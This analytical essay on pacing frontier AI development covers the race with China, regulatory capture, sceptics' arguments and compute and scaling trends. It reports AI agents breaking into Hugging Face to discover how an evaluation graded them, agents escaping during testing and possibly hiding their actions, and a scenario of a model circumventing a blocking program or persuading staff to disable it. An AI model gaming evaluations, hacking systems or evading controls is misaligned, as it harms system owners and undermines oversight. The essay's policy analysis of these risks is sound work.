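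Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement progress but thought it played down the danger. He wanted the signatories to ask for an option to stop, and he doubted that security measures and oversight would do much against a self-improving system. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but replied that many people would not have signed a statement that included the word "stop".

The vagueness that attracted signatures also has drawbacks. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack proposals nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. He expects governments to attempt pacing anyway, and to adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

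### China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has rejected a pause, arguing that China would not pause too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters."

This is a strong objection to a long halt by the United States alone, but a weaker one to a modest slowdown. Amodei answers that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China by other means, such as export controls. But he estimates the lead at 6–12 months, which limits how much America can slow down. If China kept going at full speed, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

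China might not keep going at full speed, however. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies benefit from American models. Nobody knows how large this effect is. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, pacing American development would shrink the US lead much less than Bessent fears.

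Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not by itself give a country military dominance. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI that had become powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. The race argument depends on AI being both powerful enough to decide a conflict between states and obedient to whichever state builds it.

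### Regulatory capture and self-restraint

Critics on the left and right suspect that AI companies want rules that would protect their own position. Competitors who agree to limit output can break antitrust law, which is why Amodei thinks some forms of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the companies of wanting to form a cartel. These are good objections to a private deal, but weaker ones to a legal limit on the pace of development, because companies would not have to negotiate it among themselves.

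In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, his account of why he signed, Google engineer O'Callahan (2026) replies that every signatory he knows is sincere. They may well be, but that does not settle the matter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Amodei compares outside evaluators at AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to have those supervisors. Evaluators who depended on a company's goodwill and earned far less than its staff would either be outmatched or end up applying for jobs there.

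Amodei partly answers this in his second essay. He now wants a federal law to require embedded evaluators, wants states to be free to pass stricter rules, and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company that only wanted protection from regulation would be more likely to ask Congress to block stricter state rules and reduce its liability.

A simpler complaint is that these companies are asking governments to make them stop something they could stop on their own. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The companies reply, as the table shows, that a developer that stops alone loses its position and the race continues. This only partly excuses them, because a company can slow down somewhat without stopping, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next large training run. John Schulman, the chief scientist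 of Thinking Machines and one of the signatories, wants the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

Companies that really want rules for everyone should welcome them when legislators propose them. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, says OpenAI has instead tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. A company might have good objections to a particular bill, but fear of falling behind is a poor reason to oppose mandatory audits, since they would bind its competitors too.

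## The sceptics' cases

MIRI, Amodei and Pachocki want different policies, but they all think AI could escape human control and that governments should prepare now. Their critics reject this for at least three reasons, and often disagree with one another. Some computer scientists think the danger depends much more on what people let AI systems do than on how much compute goes into them. The Trump administration and its allies in the industry think fear of AI will make America lose its lead over China. Many writers on the left think talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing and benefits the companies that talk this way.

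### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think its effects will arrive over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They do not use the word to mean trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

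Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, meaning how well it performs a task, from its power, meaning how much it can change the world around it. Power depends on the money, machinery and computer access the system has. Suppose a bank uses a highly capable model to propose trades and a simple program to block any trade above a fixed size. A model trained with ten times the compute would propose better trades, but the program would still block any above that size. Narayanan and Kapoor think most future human work will consist of this kind of control: setting limits on AI systems, monitoring them and deciding what they may do.

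MIRI would answer that a sufficiently capable model could find a flaw in the blocking program, or persuade an employee to switch the program off. The two sides therefore disagree about whether people can keep limiting a system's power as its capability grows. A larger data centre mostly provides better tools if they can, but otherwise every increase in capability also gives the system more power.

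The essay's other main claim is that AI spreads slowly. It distinguishes new methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. More compute speeds up the invention of methods, but other factors limit how fast companies build products and people adopt them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI raised output by about a quarter during the hours when people used it. Most of the potential gain still depended on people changing how they worked.

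Similarly, electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines before they saw much benefit.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The company Epic sold hospitals a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, but it missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had looked accurate in testing partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators often require them to be.

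This is good evidence about hospitals and factories, but it is much less relevant to people who want to do harm. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker does not have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. They want governments to invest in resilience by strengthening defences throughout society, so that a dangerous ability does less damage when it spreads.

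Kapoor and Narayanan prefer this to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous abilities out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has been partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, since the core techniques are widely known and rival states can match the best models within months. But AI chips are also scarce physical objects, so the contrast with uranium is weaker for training a frontier model than for running a copy of one.

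They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI was normal. Thompson agreed with them about jobs but not about safety. AI models develop abilities that their makers do not foresee, and he thought this could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

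Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it guards against harm nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who are not responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. MIRI's treaty would score highly on at least the first two counts, because it would stop research to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened and would bind anyone who owned more than 16 H100s. Kapoor and Narayanan put voluntary pre-release testing near the bottom of the scale and regard export controls on chips as modest, so they object to bans rather than to government involvement as such.

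### After the incidents of summer 2026

Hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. By September the public had learned of several similar episodes. Kapoor and Narayanan responded with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), which revisits their earlier views. The table compares some of those views with what has happened since.

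| Earlier view | What happened |
|---|---|
| Risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it | The agents escaped while OpenAI was testing them |
| Companies will take basic precautions with their own agents | OpenAI did not |
| Capabilities will grow gradually enough for institutions to adapt | Hacking ability improved faster than they expected |
| Dangerous behaviour will become obvious before it does serious harm | True of the incidents found so far |
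| Economic effects will be slow | In May 2026, US growth was average and unemployment was below 5% |

The first failure matters most for the dispute over data centres. The 2025 essay had argued that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects, because benefits and risks both arose mainly from deployment. If agents can do harm before a company releases them, slow adoption protects outsiders much less. What happens inside the developer's own data centres then matters too, including how capable its unreleased models are and how many copies it runs at once.

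Kapoor and Narayanan take comfort that the agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that hid its actions well would not appear in the record. The known cases will therefore tend to make agents look worse at concealment than they are.

Security specialists mostly blamed the incidents on companies that had neglected basic precautions, while AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan largely side with the security specialists. They think existing methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that companies' extra money would do more good spent on control (restraining agents whether or not they are aligned) than on alignment. But they do not think control is solved. They want companies to be liable for what their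 agents do, and they want more research on controlling increasingly capable agents and standards for how AI companies run themselves. They also think hacking by AI may soon become common enough to require urgent action.

The most prominent academic sceptics now agree that controlling AI agents is a near-term policy concern, but they still don't treat large data centres as the thing to restrict.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) makes a narrower objection, that the word "rogue" misleadingly gives software human motives, makes good headlines and hides more important issues. This is a fair warning about language, since an agent can try to discover how a test will grade it without wishing to rebel. But the owners of a hacked computer suffer the same damage whatever word people use, and an agent that doesn't resent its operators can still be hard to stop.

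In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan argued that the framework was correct unless a discontinuity occurred, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He and Kapoor now test for such a discontinuity. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected AI research papers written by frontier agents. The three authors think AI is improving much faster at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones, and they plan to repeat the exercise as models improve.

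Those rejections seem to conflict with METR's estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic, but both could be right. Agents may write code and run experiments very quickly while people still choose which experiments to run. Progress would then be faster but not runaway, at least until agents could also choose well.

Two findings would therefore count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The first is a series of agent-written papers that expert reviewers judged worth publishing, along with a lasting acceleration at several companies. The second is serious damage by agents at a company that had used the best available control methods. The Hugging Face incident does not qualify as the second, because OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions.

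### Doubts about scaling

Some researchers doubt that today's methods will produce very capable systems, however much compute developers use. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to start a company based on a different approach. He thinks models trained mainly to predict text learn too little about the physical world and cannot plan well. Gary Marcus, the Stargate critic, thinks such models will remain unreliable without other methods of reasoning. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

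Emily Bender, a computational linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, go further in *The AI Con* (2025). According to Phillips's summary in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), they see AI as elaborate autocomplete that pieces words together without understanding them.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on any of this. Their case concerns what happens after a model becomes capable, so it is meant to hold even if models keep improving quickly. Interest in their essay rose when GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, which puzzled them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they asked how good people's evidence could have been if one product had changed their minds.

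The sceptics' more specific predictions have done badly. In 2022 LeCun argued that no amount of text would teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the following year, models trained mainly on text were answering questions like that correctly. Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in 2022 as well, and GPT-4 appeared a year later. The AAAI survey predates the models that carried out the 2026 attacks. A system that breaks into a real company's computers seems to be more than autocomplete, and even if that description were accurate, it would give the company little reassurance.

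The broader claim is difficult to test because "current methods" keep changing. Developers have added long training by trial and error, more time to reason, and tools such as web browsers. If a new model succeeds, a sceptic can credit these additions rather than scale. This distinction matters less for policy on data centres, because the additions also use a great deal of compute, as do the experiments through which developers discover them.

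A system also doesn't have to be generally intelligent to be dangerous. A model could be very bad at running a business but excellent at finding flaws in software. If the sceptics are right, the superintelligence MIRI warns about may be a long way off, but a hospital's computer network would be no safer. Their view would be hard to defend if a model of essentially the present design learned an unfamiliar job from experience about as quickly as a capable person does, without its developer preparing it for that job.

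### The American lead

The Trump administration's argument is mainly about China. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", but by building. That July, the White House titled its AI strategy *Winning the Race*. Scott Bessent's more recent rejection of a pause continues this approach.

Its best-known advocates outside the cabinet are David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump chose as his AI adviser, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has also helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules.

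The strongest version of their argument is as follows. America's lead is small, and American rules, whether federal or Californian, do not bind Chinese developers. Rules require time and money as soon as they take effect, even though the catastrophe they guard against may never happen. The lead also tends to sustain itself, because programmers around the world build on whichever country's chips and models are best. If America gives up its lead out of fear, the world will still get powerful AI, but from a government that is no more careful and allows much less freedom.

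Amodei accepts all of that and still thinks AI is dangerous, but Sacks disagrees about the danger. In August 2025 he argued that "doomer narratives" had wrongly predicted that one model would start to improve itself and leave the rest behind. Instead, he said, the leading companies' models were clustered close together and seemed to be specialising. He was right about the clustering at the time, and it is a good reply to anyone who expected a single project to dominate the world by 2025.

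But if no developer can pull far ahead, the case for racing is weaker, because being a few months behind China would be unpleasant but probably survivable. A small lead would become decisive only if AI began to improve itself very quickly, which is when MIRI and Amodei expect control to be hardest. Sacks's view that the race is all-important and the danger slight therefore depends on a middle case, in which leads last but AI remains manageable.

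Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which countries gain from AI by adopting it well over several decades. Adoption that slow makes AI less frightening, but it also means that releasing a frontier model six weeks late hardly matters. An opponent of regulation therefore can't easily cite slow adoption to play down AI's risks and then ignore it when objecting to a short delay.

In November 2025 Huang told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, and complained of Western cynicism, a tangle of American state rules and China's cheaper energy. He soon softened this, saying China was "nanoseconds behind" and America should race ahead and win over the world's developers. He measures the lead largely by how many developers use American technology, so he wants Nvidia to be able to sell chips in China. Anthropic measures it by who has the most compute, and wants to stop those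 sales. Both say they are protecting America's position. Huang's policy would also earn Nvidia a great deal of money, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

How much a rule would shorten the lead over China depends a lot on the type of rule. This example assumes a lead of nine months, the middle of Amodei's estimate, and no change in Chinese progress.

- A one-month test before each release would make the public wait a month for each model. The developer could keep training the next one in the meantime, so its research lead might not shrink at all.
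- A rule that slowed American research by 10% would cost 1.2 months of progress a year, and would use up the lead in seven and a half years.
- A rule that halved the speed of research would cost six months a year, and the lead would be gone in eighteen months.

The argument from competition is therefore a much stronger objection to halving the speed of research than to testing, against which it is weak. The administration has not opposed all oversight. *Winning the Race* called on the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and by May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were discussing reports that an executive order on voluntary pre-release tests was coming.

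Most of the other sceptics do not base their case on the race. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose some of the same rules as Sacks, but they argue that restrictions would deprive the public of useful tools in order to stop a few criminals. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics of Superintelligence* that talk of an arms race makes recklessness look patriotic and rules out cooperation before anyone has tried it.

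A few years of stricter American rules during which Chinese developers gained no ground would be strong evidence against the competition argument. There is already weaker evidence, because China was only months behind while Washington imposed few binding limits on frontier models. Most of its catching up must therefore have had causes other than regulation, such as the smuggled chips that Anthropic complains about. An accident could also shrink America's lead more than a rule would. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the public reaction to this summer's incidents as fierce, even though the harm was relatively small. A highly destructive incident might lead Congress to impose the kind of halt Sacks most wants to avoid.

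### Extinction talk and present harm

In his December 2025 Noema essay, O'Sullivan mainly criticizes the idea of superintelligence. He argues that executives gain power by warning about it. If AI might destroy humanity, the people who understand it seem indispensable, enormous investment in building it "safely" seems reasonable, and ordinary rules about wages or privacy seem petty. He regards the arrival of superintelligence as a political choice, although its promoters present it as inevitable.

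O'Sullivan writes that AI is already doing harm. Handheld devices direct Amazon's warehouse workers and time their breaks. Hundreds of thousands of content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of violence and child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them. Police use facial recognition to identify protesters. He thinks people could deal with these problems through ordinary politics, and that time spent debating imaginary machines is wasted.

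An earlier essay in Scientific American made much the same argument after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. It called wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography the real threat, rather than AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

Only some of these harms come from the buildout, most clearly pollution. O'Sullivan reports that Elon Musk's AI company releases between 1,200 and 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other hazardous pollutants, such as formaldehyde, in Boxtown, a working-class and largely Black part of Memphis. Campaigners elsewhere also object to data centres' use of water and electricity. These harms grow with the size and number of data centres, so calling for fewer data centres is a fitting response.

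The financial risk also grows with the buildout. O'Sullivan fears that investors will keep the profits if AI succeeds and the public will pay for stranded data centres if it does not. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* argues that a collapse in AI investment threatens millions of American jobs more than automation does. The spending is certainly large enough to justify concern about this risk.

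Warehouse monitoring and facial recognition, by contrast, need only pattern matching at scale, as O'Sullivan himself points out. Amazon's handheld devices would still work if a government banned every new gigawatt data centre. These harms call for labour and privacy laws, regardless of one's views on superintelligence.

Military use falls somewhere between the two. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), blames exaggerated claims about AI for its premature use in war and health care, where people who do not know the technology well may accept its mistakes. He fears systems that are less capable than their users think, which is nearly the reverse of MIRI's worry. More compute might reduce these systems' errors while making people trust them even more.

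### Who gains from the warnings

In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk urged a slowdown within about a week of each other, and several writers suspected their motives. Richard Seymour, a British socialist author, had already dismissed AI risk on social media as "100 percent bullshit". His Jacobin article *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really advertising the importance of their own work and asking for unprecedented investment.

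In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (Byline Times), Ahmed (2026) accuses AI companies of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals and gain influence over regulation. Whether regulation would hurt smaller rivals depends on which rules are adopted. O'Sullivan complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put its toughest duties on developers of models above a compute threshold. Such a rule mainly burdens the largest companies and leaves small ones alone. A ban on releasing open-weight models would help the leading companies far more, so Ahmed's suspicion makes most sense for that kind of proposal.

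Lennard (2026), in The Intercept article *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes the more careful argument that, whatever the executives' motives, talk of existential risk gives them a convenient way to avoid discussing harms that everyone can already see. She also finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum.

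Two facts she mentions count against the wider argument. AI shares fell during that week of warnings, which would be unexpected if the warnings were a sales pitch, although a few days of trading cannot settle much. If opposition to data centres was growing while executives talked about extinction, the talk was not an effective distraction.

O'Sullivan offers better evidence that commercial interests prevail inside the companies. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set aside their mission when it conflicts with profit. That may be right, but it makes loss of control more worrying. If the danger is real, people should not trust a company that puts profit first to manage it.

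O'Sullivan's evidence that governments neglect present harms is weaker. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, before the essay appeared. As O'Sullivan acknowledges, the order also covered civil rights, labour and discrimination. The European Union's AI Act regulates present uses as well as the largest models. These are signs that lawmakers can address both kinds of harm in one law, even if they give one too little weight.

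### Phillips's reply from the left

Leigh Phillips answered Seymour a day later in the same socialist magazine, Jacobin. Phillips accepts that the suspicion is reasonable. Silicon Valley has promoted expensive failures before, such as Mark Zuckerberg's Metaverse, and earlier predictions of doom, from the millennium bug to black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, did not come true. But he argues that past false alarms don't prove there is no danger now. As in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", they make people ignore the real threat when it comes, so each new warning needs to be judged on its evidence.

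Phillips then points to people who are worried and have no AI products to sell. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned of risks to the banking system. The UK's AI Security Institute has shifted its attention to hacking and catastrophic risks. Jacob Coxon said, as he left Anthropic, that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Phillips also notes that someone can doubt that AI will kill everyone and still think it is much more dangerous than Seymour does.

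A list of serious people who are worried about AI risk is a good answer to the claim that the risk is nothing but public relations, but it does less to show how large the risk is. The magazine editor Nathan Robinson asked how AI would kill everyone, and such a list does not answer that question.

The security scholar Sean Lawson thinks lists of this kind do damage. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (2026), he argues that lurid stories about technology helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s. In *The Day After 2* (2026), he objects that journalists treat important people's worry as evidence of a threat. AI companies were reported in October to be rehearsing for a catastrophe within 6–12 months, most likely a cyberattack that would cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Lawson calls this scenario a script that cybersecurity officials have used for thirty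 years.

That forecast at least has a deadline, October 2027. Lawson will have been badly wrong if AI causes such an attack by then. If it doesn't, his case will be stronger but not conclusive, because the companies could reply that their warnings led people to fix the weaknesses in time.

The distraction argument is harder to test, because it makes separate claims about motives and about attention. The claim about motives would look much weaker if the companies that warn of extinction kept supporting rules, including those on pollution and working conditions, after the rules began to cost them money. The claim about attention would fail if laws against present harms advanced at least as fast in the places where people talk most about extinction as elsewhere. Bernie Sanders is already an awkward case for that claim, because he is one of the best-known critics of concentrated wealth in American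 politics and also wants to ban superintelligence.

Opinion on the left has moved quickly. In February, Kagan-Kans (2026) complained in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left as a movement had refused to engage seriously with AI. By September, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, was telling readers of The Nation to be afraid and calling for aggressive regulation. Garrison Lovely argued in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) that the dangers are real and that managing them means taking on the AI industry's concentrated power.

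Sceptics do not share a single position. Lee Vinsel, who coined "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power, finds in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". Four days later, the education writer Audrey Watters published a talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), objecting to Narayanan and Kapoor's label. Many people worried about superintelligence also reject the label, but they do so because they think AI is too powerful to be called normal.

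## How much compute will arrive, and what capability it buys

The argument for urgency depends on compute growing quickly for several more years and on that growth making models more capable. Rapid growth looks likely until about 2028, because companies have already started constructing many of the buildings and committed money for the chips. It is harder to say how much more capable this will make models, because better methods have also always contributed to progress, and in 2026 progress seems to have sped up for reasons beyond the number of chips.

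### Chips sold and chips used for training

Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. These two rates can't both continue for long, because the largest training run would need a growing share of the world's chips. At these rates, chip sales would grow about 16-fold over three years and training compute 125-fold, so the largest run would need about eight times its present share.

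Longer runs can close part of this gap, because the same chips do twice as much work in twice the time. Frontier training runs have grown 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI. Three more years of that growth would make runs 2.7 times as long, so the share of chips would have to rise only threefold.

But a training run is only worth continuing up to a point. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts earlier, its chips have more time to work, but it has to use older methods and chips. Epoch's central estimates are that methods improve threefold a year and that hardware improves 1.35-fold for the same price, or about 4.05-fold together. If the developer can't change anything during the run, the value of a run lasting T years is proportional to T × 4.05^(−T), which is greatest when T = 1/ln 4.05, or 0.71 years (8.6 months). An 18-month run would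 produce a model hardly better than a three-month run would.

On current trends, frontier training will reach this limit around May 2027, though Epoch's 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster research would lower the limit. If methods improved ninefold a year, the best length for a training run would be under five months. So the more AI speeds up research, the less reason a developer has to commit a site the size of Hyperion to one run for most of a year.

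Once training runs stop getting longer, a developer that wants fivefold growth in training compute needs more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Eight times that share would be 80–120% of the total. OpenAI could instead use more of its existing compute for final training runs, but that would leave less for customers and experiments.

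For a few years, the leading companies can grow faster than the industry by taking chips that would otherwise have gone to others. In Epoch's example, two companies that start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute, and quadruple their own each year while the world's stock triples, would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. To keep quadrupling their compute each year, they would have to increase spending about 2.7-fold a year, even if compute per dollar kept improving at the present rate of 1.49-fold a year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029, or more than 6% of the world's present economic output. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to make the whole economy grow much faster.

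Construction time adds to the problem. A gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build, and at fivefold annual growth the largest training run would become 29 times as large in that time. A company would therefore have to start building for a run that size before anyone knew whether one five times as large was worth the money. Epoch has also argued that larger clusters have longer lead times.

The fivefold trend will likely slow towards the growth rate of chip production, probably before 2030. This doesn't imply that progress will suddenly stop, because even if spending stayed flat, companies would add new and better chips to their old ones for years.

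### Electricity, memory and factories

Chip production may not keep growing 2.5-fold a year either. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The IEA says slow grid connections limit growth, as do shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and the agency does not expect companies to build them all. Local votes against data centres could slow construction further.

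This projection is hard to reconcile with compute growing 2.5-fold a year through 2030. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year while its computing power roughly quadrupled, so it got about a third more computing from each watt every year. At that rate, electricity use would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year to support 2.5-fold growth in compute, or 23-fold over five years. Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). If AI facilities used only a tenth of that, the IEA's projection would let their consumption grow ninefold by 2030.

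At least one of these trends must therefore change. Chip efficiency might improve much faster, or companies might find more power than the IEA expects, for instance by building their own gas plants. If neither happens, AI would use up the IEA's entire projected increase by about the start of 2029, or sooner if its starting share was more than a tenth. Hyperion and the other sites now under construction would have time to open before then.

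Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives another reason to expect slower growth. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch some of that capacity to AI. Much of that spare capacity is now gone. One analyst it cites expects AI to take more than half of the world's production capacity for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Taking the remaining 31% would then raise AI's supply by less than half, so further growth would need new factories or better designs. Rents for four-year-old H100s, which had been falling, have begun to rise sharply. High prices encourage chipmakers to expand, but they also reflect an existing shortage of chips.

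### From compute to prediction

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, developers adjust a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's loss measures how badly it does this. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92, and at 50% its loss would be 0.69. Researchers also call this measure log-perplexity.

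In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues showed that loss falls as a power law in compute. The podcast CoRecursive reproduces their plots. One common way to write the law is

L = E + aC^(−b)

where the symbols mean:

- L is the loss.
- C is the training compute.
- E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
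- a sets how far the loss is above E at a given amount of compute.
- b sets how fast that distance shrinks as compute grows.

If we use the invented values E = 1, a = 1 and b = 0.15, and measure C in multiples of today's largest run, today's loss would be 2. Ten times the compute would reduce it to 1.71, a hundred times to 1.50 and a thousand times to 1.35. Every tenfold increase removes 29% of the remaining loss above E, so each one takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by less.

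The law also implies that a slowdown in compute growth would reduce improvement by much less than it reduces compute. In this example, the loss after three years would be 1.48 with fivefold annual growth and 1.66 with 2.5-fold annual growth. In the slower case, a developer would have an eighth of the compute but still get about two thirds of the improvement.

### From prediction to dangerous skills

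OpenAI published its own models' losses in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods use the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. The table uses the figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the probability that a predictor would give each correct token if it gave them all the same probability.

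| Model | Loss on OpenAI's test code | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

GPT-4 and a model that does groundbreaking mathematics differ by about seven percentage points in the last column, so small changes in loss can evidently matter a great deal. One reason is that small errors compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, has a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. Breaking into a company's network may take many steps, so the ability to do it could appear suddenly even while the loss falls smoothly.

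Loss is also an average over many kinds of text, so the same drop could come from a model getting slightly better at predicting punctuation and variable names or much better at predicting the few lines that contain a security flaw. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can now say that important mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76, but it can't predict the loss at which a dangerous hacking ability will begin.

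OpenAI's data give a stronger reason not to rely on loss alone. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses, but GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining, from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks) and from letting models reason at length before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, finds that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely.

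Reinforcement learning and long reasoning also use compute, so a site can make models more capable without lowering their loss, and a model can do more when its owner uses more compute to run it. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thinks AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute on their models as ordinary customers do. The figure is loose, but it suggests that tests of a public model with an ordinary amount of compute will understate what its developer can do with it.

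### Better methods and slower growth in compute

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR describes overall capability in terms of "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Epoch's central estimates are that training compute has grown fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute has grown 15-fold a year. Epoch's range for algorithmic progress is twofold to sixfold, which would put annual growth in effective compute between 10-fold and 30-fold.

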